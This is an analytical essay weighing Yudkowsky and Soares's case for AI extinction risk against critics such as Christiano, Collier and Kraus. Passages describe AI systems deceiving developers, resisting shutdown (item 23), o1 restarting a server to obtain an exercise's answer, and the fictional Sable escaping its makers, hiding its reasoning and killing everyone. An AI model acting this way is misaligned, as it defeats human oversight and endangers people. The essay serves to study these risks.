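# Judging the case that superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone: critics and replies, 2022–2025

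## The authors, the two texts and the three charges

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an artificial intelligence far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky presented the technical side of the case in June 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (the 2022 list), an online post with 43 numbered reasons to expect that efforts to make such an AI safe will fail. In September 2025, he and Soares presented the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the book). Some critics of the two texts think the danger is unreal, while others work on the danger themselves. Much of the criticism comes down to three charges: that the authors are more certain than their argument justifies, that nothing could count against their claims, and that they rely on persuasive wording where they lack reasons.

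### The authors and their institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. At first he aimed to build a superintelligence. Clara Collier writes in *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, that he soon came to fear superintelligence and turned the institute towards its risks. The institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013 according to the EA Forum, or 2014 according to Collier. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director a year later and is now president.

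According to MIRI (2025), the institute's main work until about 2022 was technical research on how to build such an AI without catastrophe. By December 2020 Soares judged that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) the institute reported a new top priority, public communication and policy change. Its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop development. The 2022 list dates from the shift between these priorities. MIRI wrote the book after the shift, to change what politicians and voters do.

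Yudkowsky has had considerable influence on the industry he wants to halt. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, read him avidly, and that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major backer. Sam Altman of OpenAI once said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else".

### The terms of the argument

By "superintelligence", the authors mean an AI better than humans at every, or nearly every, mental task. No such system exists, and they do not claim that current chatbots could kill everyone. In 2022, Yudkowsky mostly wrote "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), a looser term for an AI with a wide range of human-level abilities. Jakub Kraus (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that the authors avoid "AGI" in the book because people disagree so much about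 its meaning.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue goals that its makers intend or that people can live with. The word ordinarily covers modest things, such as a chatbot that answers honestly and declines to help with crimes. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky sets a much lower bar for behavior, asking only that the AI leave somebody alive ("if there are any survivors, you solved alignment"). But he applies it to a machine powerful enough to kill everyone, which makes his standard much harder to meet. A critic who points to well-behaved chatbots and an author who replies that nobody has aligned anything yet may therefore both be right, because they mean different things by the word.

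Gradient descent is the training method behind today's systems. A neural network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn an input (some text, say) into an output (a guess at the next word). Training repeats one loop. A program measures how wrong the output was, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and moves the weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error:

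new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

If a network has a single weight *w* and an error of (*w* − 3)², the slope at *w* = 0 is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.6. The next slope is −4.8, which moves the weight to 1.08, and so on towards 3. Real systems do this with billions of weights and trillions of words. No engineer writes down what the system should want during this process; the adjustments depend only on measured error. Kraus notes that nobody can look at 500 billion of the finished numbers and see what behaviour they add up to. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". Few of their critics in AI research dispute that description, but they disagree with the pair about what sort of goals such a process tends to produce. Yudkowsky and Soares argue by analogy with evolution that training will miss its target, as natural selection did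 when it produced humans who do not aim to spread their genes.

The argument relies heavily on two older ideas. Orthogonality is the thesis that high intelligence can serve almost any goal. A chess program with its scoring rule reversed would search just as skilfully for ways to lose. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that most goals give an agent reasons to seek power and resources. A machine for running a port and a machine for finding prime numbers would both do better with more computers and worse if somebody switched them off. Yudkowsky takes both theses for granted in the 2022 list and refers readers who doubt them to other introductions. The two theses are not enough to show that AI would cause extinction. Orthogonality implies only that a superintelligence could have inhuman goals. To show that it probably would, the authors need a claim about what training produces, and to show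 that the result would be fatal, they need a further claim that people could not stop the machine.

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. The book's title is a conditional claim about what follows if something is built in a certain way, and a person can assign a credence to the conditional itself. Someone could be 99 percent sure that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence, think there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will, and so put the chance of the whole disaster at just under 50 percent. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That figure is for the whole disaster, so it also requires near-certainty that somebody will build a superintelligence, which the title doesn't claim.

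### From "Death with Dignity" to the reviews of the book

- 1 April 2022. Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", in which he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and that survival was "unattainable". The title and one of the answers in the post were April Fool's jokes, but the pessimism was serious. In one reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the writer granted for argument's sake that humanity was very likely doomed, and objected that the slogan was demotivating.
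- 5 June 2022. Yudkowsky (2022) published *AGI ruin*, the 2022 list, on the forum LessWrong.
- 19 June 2022. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answered with one long list of agreements and a longer one of disagreements.
- March 2023. Yudkowsky made the case to a mass readership in TIME. In the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he asked governments to adopt policies that could include a military strike on a "rogue datacenter".
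- 16 September 2025. The book came out. Soares, in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, had announced it as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience.
- September to December 2025. Reviews followed from Collier in the magazine *Asterisk*, from Transformer, from the bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz, from Adam Becker in *The Atlantic*, and on 5 December from Kraus in *Lawfare*.

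Most of these reviewers share the worry to some degree. Collier says she does, but disputes the argument. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, counts himself among the uncertain and confused majority of people in AI safety, and reports that when he was giving out grants and asked MIRI what set it apart, the answer was "moral clarity". Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the book against nearly all its critics but agrees that its authors are overconfident. The same round-up includes a reviewer called Nostream, who puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who grants that rogue AI is a real possibility and that alignment is unsolved but finds things "not nearly as worrying" as the book claims. Becker does not share the worry, and an encyclopedia article on the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,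 quotes his verdict that the authors are earnest, are not grifters, and "are just wrong".

If Nostream is right, the authors have overstated a danger that would still justify drastic caution, while Becker's view, if right, leaves little to be cautious about. A reader who counts both simply as "critics of the book" will misjudge how much expert opinion is against its practical advice.

The book proposes an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence (the halt), which would end much of an AI company's business and probably make its employees' shares lose much of their value. An employee who reviews the book therefore has a financial interest in the verdict, but also knows the training methods at first hand, so it is sensible to give such reviewers' assurances less weight but still consider their arguments. None of the reviewers in the timeline worked for an AI company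 when they wrote. Christiano came closest, having run OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021). His reply to the 2022 list also presents a report from that centre as a more thorough treatment of the same difficulties, so he was defending his own research programme as well as a view of the risk.

MIRI depends on donations from people alarmed by its warnings. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $3.4 million from the campaign that followed the book, then $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it.

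### How well the book sold

The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Apple Books correctly calls it an "instant New York Times bestseller". MIRI gives its rank as number 7 on the nonfiction list. According to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, it reached number 7 on the combined print and e-book list and number 8 on the hardcover list.

The trade figures are more modest. In its launch week, which ended on 20 September, the book ranked 13th in nonfiction on Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) list. The rankings come from BookScan, which collects sales data from shops, wholesalers and distributors (Publishers Weekly, 2025). A week later the book had dropped out of the top 25 in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), where the 25th-ranked title sold 3,694 copies. It was also absent from the following week's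 list (Publishers Weekly, 2025).

These lists also set an upper limit on the book's print sales in its launch week, when it ranked four places below David McCullough's *History Matters*, at number 9. *History Matters* had sold 15,205 copies by 27 September, 5,988 of them in the final week, so it sold at most 9,217 in the launch week, and the book sold fewer. These figures exclude e-books and audiobooks, and MIRI has given no total. MIRI claims a wider reach, saying that interviews have had millions of views and that members of Congress told it the book had affected their thinking. On the BookScan figures, far more people have probably met the argument through the title or a talk-show segment than by reading the book's 60,000 words, which makes any complaint about the wording more important.

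### The three charges

Overconfidence means more certainty than the argument supports. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano makes the charge repeatedly, calling some of Yudkowsky's assertions "wildly overconfident". Testing the charge means comparing, at least roughly, the credence the authors express with the credence their reasons would give a careful reader who started without a view. The charge can hold even if the disaster happens, just as a forecaster with evidence for a 60 percent chance of rain was wrong to announce 99 percent even if it rained. It can also hold if the authors' practical advice is right. Mowshowitz thinks the authors are overconfident but still thinks nobody should build superintelligent AI.

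Unfalsifiability means that no observation could count against the claim. An observation *E* counts against a claim *H* when *E* is less likely if *H* is true than if *H* is false:

P(*E* | *H*) < P(*E* | not *H*)

If no possible *E* satisfies this, the claim is unfalsifiable. Read literally, the charge fails, because a superintelligence built with present methods that left humanity alive for decades would refute the book. But nobody should want to run that experiment, and if the authors are right, nobody would survive to record the result. The more useful question is whether anything people could observe before superintelligence is built should make the authors less confident, and whether they have said what it is.

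Critics often conflate this charge with two related complaints. Christiano says Yudkowsky has made too few concrete predictions, which leaves his track record "impossible to assess", but someone can make too few predictions and still hold a testable view. Collier says the book's thesis is "selectively permeable to evidence", meaning that the authors cite facts about current AI when those facts help and fall back on pure reasoning when they don't. This complaint concerns how the authors handle evidence, and it presupposes that relevant evidence exists.

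Rhetorical excess means wording or tone that persuades beyond the reasons given. Christiano thought the 2022 list was "mostly aimed at rhetoric or pedagogy", and Transformer's reviewer finds the book's core arguments fairly intuitive but calls its prose "unbearably smug". Smug prose can still claim exactly what its author has shown, however, and an alarming sentence is not excessive merely because it alarms. Yudkowsky and Soares write of their central claim that they "are not exaggerating for effect". If that is sincere, the title states what they believe, and a critic who thinks the belief too strong is making the first charge again. To make the third charge separately, a critic has to find places where a parable, a story or a turn of phrase would leave a reader more convinced than the accompanying argument warrants.

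## Establish what the texts claim and how certain they are

To test the case for overconfidence, we need to know exactly what it claims and how confident its authors are. The 2022 list makes a series of separate points, while the book develops one continuous argument. Their reasoning overlaps a great deal, but the book attaches different conditions to its claims and takes a different view of what people can still do.

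### The six parts of the 2022 list

Yudkowsky introduces his points as a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which he published after failing several times to write something better. Headings divide the 43 items into six parts.

| Part | Items | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–9 | Why the problem is lethal, and why nobody can avoid it by building only weak AIs |
| B.1 | 10–15 | Why good behaviour learned in safe training may fail in dangerous conditions |
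| B.2 | 16–24 | Why training does not give an AI the goals its makers intend |
| B.3 | 25–33 | Why looking inside an AI, or checking its outputs, would not make it safe |
| B.4 | 34–36 | Why setting AIs against each other, or locking one up, would fail |
| C | 37–43 | Why the people working on the problem are not on course to solve it |

In part A, Yudkowsky explains why he cares only about very powerful systems. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to (item 4). A developer who builds only weak, safe AIs gains little, because a rival will build a strong one (item 5). He concludes that somebody must use an aligned AI for a pivotal act, a large act that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one (item 6). His usual example is to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that AI runs on). He does not advocate this and uses it only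 to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be. He writes that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act (item 7), so people will have to align a machine that could kill them.

Item 2 describes one way a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. An AI with internet access emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixture produces microscopic machines that spread through the air, enter people's blood and kill them all at once. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. A critic who shows that the machines would not work has therefore refuted the example but still has to answer the general claim.

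Several of the 43 items only rebut a particular proposal, so the list is not 43 independent proofs of doom. Yudkowsky writes that item 16 alone rules out whole categories of "naive" plans, which assume an AI will adopt whatever simple target its makers train it on. A researcher whose plan doesn't make that assumption could accept item 16 in full. Part C is about the field's habits, talent and planning in 2022, and all of it could be true even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

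### The items that carry the most weight

Item 3 concerns the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but they cannot learn from a mistake that kills them. He traces "practically all of the real lethality" to this fact. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

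Item 10 explains why training does not get around the difficulty. Developers cannot correct an AI after it has killed them, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour continuing in dangerous ones. Researchers call this kind of change between training and use a distributional shift. For example, a driving system trained only in sunshine undergoes a distributional shift when it first drives in snow.

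In item 13 Yudkowsky adds that many problems will not appear in weaker systems. His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. He acknowledges that he has no data on whether this would appear early or late compared with other problems, so he guesses that it comes in the middle. On that guess, about half of the problems of superintelligence would first appear after AIs have started hiding things. Somebody who expected deception to come late would put the share much lower. He concludes, mildly by his standards, that foreseeing all the dangerous problems and reproducing them safely in a laboratory "sounds possibly kinda hard".

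In item 16, Yudkowsky infers from the evolution analogy that training an AI on an exact measure of success does not by itself make the AI aim for success on that measure. He relies heavily on evolution because he knows of no other process of this kind that has produced general intelligence.

Item 21 explains why an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not. Yudkowsky's summary is "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." False beliefs cause errors almost everywhere, so they tend to be noticed and corrected, but a wrong goal is noticed only if a test happens to expose it. For example, a navigation system with a wrong map will eventually misdirect a driver, and its makers will correct the map. If the map is right but the destination is set one street too far, every test drive that ends before the last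 turning will go perfectly.

Item 23 deals with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Suppose an AI scores 10 for fetching coffee and 0 if somebody switches it off first, so it does better by guarding the switch. If the score for being switched off rises to 20, it does better by pressing the switch itself. If both outcomes score 10, it has no reason to resist, but also no reason to keep the switch working. MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it, and Yudkowsky reports that it didn't find one. He does not offer a proof that no such formula exists.

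### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2022

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He writes that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future arrived today, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence within six months. But he thinks they don't have enough time or enough attempts to work out its contents themselves.

He would accept an AI powerful enough for the task if it had less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so he does not demand perfect safety either. He adds that anyone who could get the risk of killing everybody below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 percent "with only slightly more effort". This suggests he thinks the risk is small if people understand alignment well enough and death is nearly certain if they don't, a view that will seldom lead to a middling probability.

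In item 41 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that some of his analysis is guaranteed to be mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". His confidence varies from item to item. He writes that fast gains in ability "seem likely" (item 15) and that training an AI to accept correction is "incredibly likely to break" in unfamiliar conditions (item 24), but he states without qualification that "there are no pivotal weak acts" (item 7). Because his confidence varies and he gives no probability for the whole argument, a critic who calls the list overconfident needs to say which item they mean.

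### The argument of the book

The book states its thesis in one sentence, which its website reproduces: if anybody makes a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI at all close to today's, every person on Earth will die. The authors call this the most direct extrapolation from present knowledge, evidence and institutional conduct. They add that the default outcome is lethal "but the situation is not hopeless", because nobody has yet built a superintelligence.

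They argue for the thesis in roughly seven steps.

1. Machines can surpass people. The authors treat intelligence as skill at predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and they know of no physical law that would stop a machine from beating a brain at both. AIs that can build better AIs might shorten the path.
2. Developers grow AIs and do not design them. The authors compare reading a network's weights to reading human DNA, from which a scientist can tell eye colour but not what the person will do.
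3. Training for success produces something like wanting. OpenAI's model o1, set a hacking exercise on a server that was accidentally switched off, found a way to start the server so that it handed over the answer. The authors take this persistence as a natural product of training, because persistent behaviour wins.
4. The wants will be strange. Evolution gave people tastes that once helped them to leave descendants, and people now eat ice cream and use birth control. The authors expect an AI's preferences to be "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".
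5. An AI with strange wants has no use for people. The authors consider whether it would keep humans as workers, trading partners or pets, and answer each time that something else would serve it better. It need not hate anyone. People would die as a side effect of its plans for their resources, or because they might build it a rival.
6. The AI would win a conflict. A novice can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.
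7. Humanity gets one try. Engineers cannot fetch back a space probe to repair it, and nobody could correct a superintelligence that had already killed them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), an interview published two days after the book, Soares explains why computer security suggests that alignment is "currently nearly impossible". The word "currently" matches the conditions in the thesis. An advance in understanding could make step 4 false, and the thesis would no longer apply to anyone who built on that advance.

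### The story of Sable

The middle part of the book is a story about one way this could happen. An AI company runs many copies of a new model, Sable, which reasons in an internal code that people cannot read. The copies learn to act as one agent and to gather resources for their own aims. Sable escapes its makers, acquires money and helpers, and releases an engineered disease that devastates the world and leaves it dependent on AI. People have already lost control by the time Sable makes itself vastly more intelligent, and what it then does to the planet kills everyone.

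Yudkowsky and Soares try to stop readers from treating the plot as a forecast. At many points Sable tries several tactics, one works, and it doesn't matter which. They also give Sable obstacles that a real AI might not face, and explain at the end that they chose a near-future date only for convenience. Finding one tactic implausible therefore does little to weaken the argument. Three features matter more, because the story would go differently if any one were missing: Sable's copies cooperate, Sable gets well ahead of every other AI, and nobody who notices it can organise an effective response.

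Some people will know Sable from 80,000 Hours' film about the book instead. The film's reference page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, has an entry comparing the two versions of the story.

### The terms of the halt

The authors ask governments to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful AIs into places that observers from several treaty powers can monitor. They admit that nobody knows how many chips would be fatal, so they suggest a low threshold, "eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". It would be illegal to have nine such chips "in your garage, unmonitored by the international authority". Larger collections could remain at supervised sites, where inspectors would check that nobody used them to advance AI.

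The authors would also outlaw publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques. They say that if a nuclear-armed country rejected the treaty and started building a datacentre to advance AI, the treaty powers should ask it to stop and offer it membership on equal terms. If it went ahead, the treaty powers should destroy the datacentre by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatened to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

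*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the authors' website, fills in the details. Its drafters stress that they are not policymakers and that their figures are guesses. They would limit unmonitored chips to the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and note that this is twice the book's limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new international agency, which could refuse or pause them. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

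The chip limit and the training limit fit together. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. Somebody who secretly used them to reach the ban would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶ per second) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

and that assumes the chips run at full theoretical speed throughout. At the book's limit of eight, it would take four years. Gathering the larger clusters also serves enforcement. In the commentary to *Article V Chip Consolidation* the drafters point out that treaty members could more easily check that the chips were switched off, or destroy them if a country kept breaking the rules.

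### The claim, the credence and the proof

Reviewers often run together three things: the conditional claim, the authors' own credence, and what the book tries to prove.

The thesis is conditional and doesn't say when superintelligence will be built. The authors consider the timing a hard call, but they think the outcome if somebody builds it soon can be "an easy call", given enough background knowledge and careful reasoning. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates two further claims from the thesis: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with something like modern methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better methods. A reader can accept the thesis and reject either of these.

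How much the thesis covers depends on the phrase "anything remotely like". A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post about quoting a personal probability of disaster, objects that developers will not use present techniques to build superintelligence, so an estimate that assumes those techniques could greatly overstate the danger. Harms himself thinks there may be several "paradigm shifts" before superintelligence arrives. If the shifts are large enough, the thesis could be true and yet not apply to the AI that people eventually build. The authors plainly mean to include the near descendants of today's methods, but the phrase doesn't specify how different a method must be to fall outside the thesis.

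The texts also define "superintelligence" differently. The draft treaty defines it as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This makes step 6 true by definition, since a machine that could not win would not count as superintelligent. Step 6 still needs an argument under the book's definition.

The only figures for credence come from Yudkowsky himself. The 99.5 percent that he gave Roose first appeared in a New York Times profile of him (2025). *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) puts his prediction "north of 99%" and compares it with a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for "extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction" was 5 percent. The 99.5 percent is hard to reconcile with the book's message of hope, because it leaves at most one chance in 200 for all routes to survival combined, including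 the halt. But Yudkowsky gave that figure when he first met Roose, some time before the book came out, and he may have changed his mind since.

Yudkowsky dislikes such numbers. In the thread quoted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that a useful figure would depend on what people do, that two people with the same figure may hold quite different views, and that most people lack the training to express one meaningfully. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Another commenter replies that someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's should give bottom-line estimates. The reply has some force, since Yudkowsky does give such estimates and readers can compare them with his reasons.

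People disagree more about what the book tries to prove. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, complained that the authors had not made the case for extreme pessimism. Harms replies that this misreads their thesis, which is that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, not that readers should believe so "with >90% probability". He attributes the authors' own pessimism to years of searching for solutions and finding none, an experience that a short introductory book cannot convey. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors is making an error.

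Harms is right that nobody should become nearly certain of a controversial claim by reading one book. But Yudkowsky and Soares encouraged readers to expect more from their book than he allows. They describe the challenge as beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill, and add "It isn't close." In *Resources for Introduction*, the first of the book's online supplements, they write that they meant the book to stand on its own and "cover the entire core argument". A reader who believes them will look in the book for arguments that justify its confident tone. One reader who did so made "The Book Doesn't Argue Its Thesis" the first of three criticisms in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus, in Lawfare, calls the thesis "unproven" because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen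 before the first superhuman AI exists.

A commenter on Harms's essay suggested that the authors could easily have warned readers in the introduction that they would present only the basic arguments, and that their reasons for near-certainty would not fit in a short book. The commenter agreed with Harms that the book should not raise anyone's credence above 90 percent. Both sides of this dispute therefore accept that the book alone does not justify the authors' level of certainty, but they disagree about whether the authors owed readers a notice saying so.

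### What changed between 2022 and 2025

In item 4 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote, "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI' because GPUs are everywhere". He added that restraint by the powerful only buys time, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth". Three years later, he and Soares asked governments to attempt such a halt by monitoring chips and banning the publication of techniques. This is only a partial reversal, because the 2022 list had already made an exception for a halt of that kind. The larger change is in who is supposed to prevent the disaster. In 2022 it was an aligned AI performing a pivotal act, though Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build one, and by 2025 it was governments acting together.

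The later argument also depends less on the speed of AI progress. In item 15, Yudkowsky expected that a sharp gain in ability would break many safeguards at once. Harms writes that the book's core argument does not depend on how fast AI improves, and Sable wins control before its fastest self-improvement begins.

Readers who look up the 2022 list today may find a different text. MIRI hosts an edition last updated on 21 May 2025, four months before the book came out. It keeps item 4, including the statement that people cannot just decide not to build AGI. "Pivotal act" has mostly become "pivotal use", and a new opening explains orthogonality and instrumental convergence. Part C is now a few unnumbered paragraphs, leaving 36 numbered items. Yudkowsky has added a complaint that AI developers take less care than the engineers of an ordinary bridge, and a forecast that on the present course self-replicating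 probes will spread from the former location of Earth at nearly the speed of light. He has cut item 41, including his admission that some of his analysis must be wrong.

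## Test the 2022 list against the objections of researchers who share the worry

Two weeks after Yudkowsky posted the 2022 list, Paul Christiano answered it in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", perhaps in an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. He doubts that a strong consensus about the danger will form before AI systems threaten human survival, and he thinks there is a good chance that the world would respond unproductively even if one did. In 2019 he put the odds that humanity would rise to such a challenge at 50-50, and COVID lowered his estimate.

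He also accepts much of the technical argument. He agrees that training an AI to earn a reward (a score that training tries to raise) does not generally make it want the reward, which is close to Yudkowsky's item 16. A capable enough AI could have almost any goal and still score well, because scoring well would help it keep its influence over the world. Christiano also thinks training instils a good model of the world more reliably than a habit such as being nice. He expects an AI trained on records of what a kind person would do to eventually learn to predict whatever process produced the records, mistakes included, rather than become kind.

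He thinks no current alignment plan is particularly likely to work without a lot of revision. Since companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, he doesn't expect ordinary commercial failures to force them to solve it in time.

### Confidence beyond the argument

Overall, Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises many good considerations, backed by pretty clear arguments, but makes confident assertions "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". For instance, he finds many of Yudkowsky's points about how AIs behave in situations unlike their training roughly right, but too loosely reasoned to support a conclusion several inferences away. He thinks people mostly don't know yet how these questions will turn out.

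Yudkowsky might answer that his confidence comes from twenty years of experience, which he can't fit into a list. Christiano responds that such experience should produce better predictions than other people's, and he offers to compare forecasts. Without a record of better predictions, readers can judge only the arguments.

A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky goes further. Yudkowsky said many times in their debate that he found his ideas difficult to explain, and the commenter thinks that somebody who understood them well enough to justify his confidence would have found it easier. This inference is shaky, because experts often struggle to explain what they know, and the commenter admits that some of Yudkowsky's earlier opponents were very bad at understanding him. The commenter argues more convincingly that Yudkowsky may have excellent intuitions about the broad direction of progress, but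 that these can't take into account the particular discoveries, made in a particular order, that a solution to alignment may depend on.

Christiano criticizes Yudkowsky for asserting claims without argument and labels his own disagreements "Mostly stated without argument", but his mostly need less support. He mostly claims that a question is open or that Yudkowsky is probably wrong, which a few plausible considerations can support, while Yudkowsky needs arguments strong enough to settle the question. Where Christiano makes flat claims of his own, he needs equally strong arguments.

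Another commenter, who later reviewed the post, traces most of the two men's disagreements to three questions: how suddenly AI will improve, whether researchers can align AIs built with roughly today's methods, and what kinds of argument deserve attention.

### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

Christiano calls Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat. They could also use up the "free energy" (opportunities nobody has yet taken, such as computers with weak security) that an unaligned AI would use to grow explosively.

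Partial measures could matter, as an example with invented figures shows. If unaligned AI had a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of one within ten years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Cutting the yearly chance to 1 percent would lower the ten-year chance to about 10 percent, even if no single measure stopped anyone from building anything. But 1 percent a year still adds up to about 63 percent over a century, so people would have to keep reducing it, whereas Yudkowsky wants a pivotal act because it would end the risk.

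One commenter gives reasons to doubt that aligned AIs would get to the untaken opportunities first. Their owners may not trust them to secure nuclear weapons or to improve themselves without supervision. The best defence may also be unacceptable. For example, governments might refuse to let swarms of microscopic robots spread across borders and harm wildlife, even if nothing else could stop hostile swarms. And an attacker may want something no defender wants, such as removing all the oxygen from the atmosphere, which may be much harder to prevent than to do. These points count against Christiano because the commenter grants that the aligned AIs are as capable as the unaligned one and argues that they could still lose.

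Christiano also objects to the politics of a pivotal act. He argues that an AI company powerful enough to restrict the world's computers by force could dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks winning the same restriction through ordinary politics would be a historically unusual success, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky's overall estimate of survival. Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares adopted the political route Christiano had thought more promising and asked governments for a halt. But one of Christiano's 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky is that stopping development would take a kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer.

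Zvi Mowshowitz responded to the list item by item in *On AGI Ruin*. He admits that he doesn't work in AI safety and lacks technical knowledge, and anonymous sponsors paid for his time. He agrees with most of the list but is least convinced by item 4, the claim that five more developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. That claim depends on the leader being unable to make a discovery and keep it secret, and on rivals being competent enough to use whatever they copy or steal. Mowshowitz points out that people have often overlooked things they could have worked out at any time. A longer lead would give a careful developer more time to solve alignment before anyone else could do harm.

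He also doubts item 7, the claim that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out a pivotal act, because people might find one they could perform themselves. He adds that anyone who found such an act would keep quiet about it, so the lack of public proposals is weak evidence that none exists. The logic is sound, but it gives other people little reason for hope, because they can't examine a secret plan. Yudkowsky has a similar problem. He makes a claim about every possible act, but his main evidence is that people have searched and found nothing. That justifies saying that nobody knows of a weak pivotal act, which is a much weaker claim than that none exists.

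### How useful AI becomes before it is dangerous

Christiano's alternative requires AIs that are good enough to help with alignment research but not yet able to kill everyone. He expects AIs to make small contributions, by coming up with ideas, finding problems in them and suggesting changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he thinks they can also greatly speed up alignment research. Alignment research could still fall behind. Researchers can usually measure whether an AI has become more capable, but they have no comparable measure of whether it would remain safe with more power, so AI help may speed up capabilities research more.

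In item 11, Yudkowsky denies that developers could train an AI on safe tasks that it can repeat millions of times and then use it to save the world. Christiano replies that nobody serious plans to go from one to the other in a single jump. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, with many people involved at first. A commenter reads item 11 as a dilemma that would also apply to these projects: either the small tasks leave the AI too weak for the work, or it acquires general intelligence along the way and kills people when they use it. On that reading, Christiano still has to show that an AI can be capable enough for the projects without being capable enough to kill people.

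Christiano retracted a related claim, that AIs would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they understood the world better than people do. The same commenter had doubted it, and Christiano agreed that he had been wrong. He still thinks such AIs could contribute a lot relative to human researchers, with each making up for the other's weaknesses.

### Whether people can check an AI's work

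AIs can help with alignment research only if people can tell their good proposals from their bad ones. Yudkowsky argues in items 28 to 30 that people can't do this where it matters, because an AI smarter than its checkers considers options they never would, and its proposals take effect in a world nobody fully understands. He concludes that no output people could check would be enough to save the world. Christiano calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because checking a solution is much easier than producing one "in virtually every domain" of research and development.

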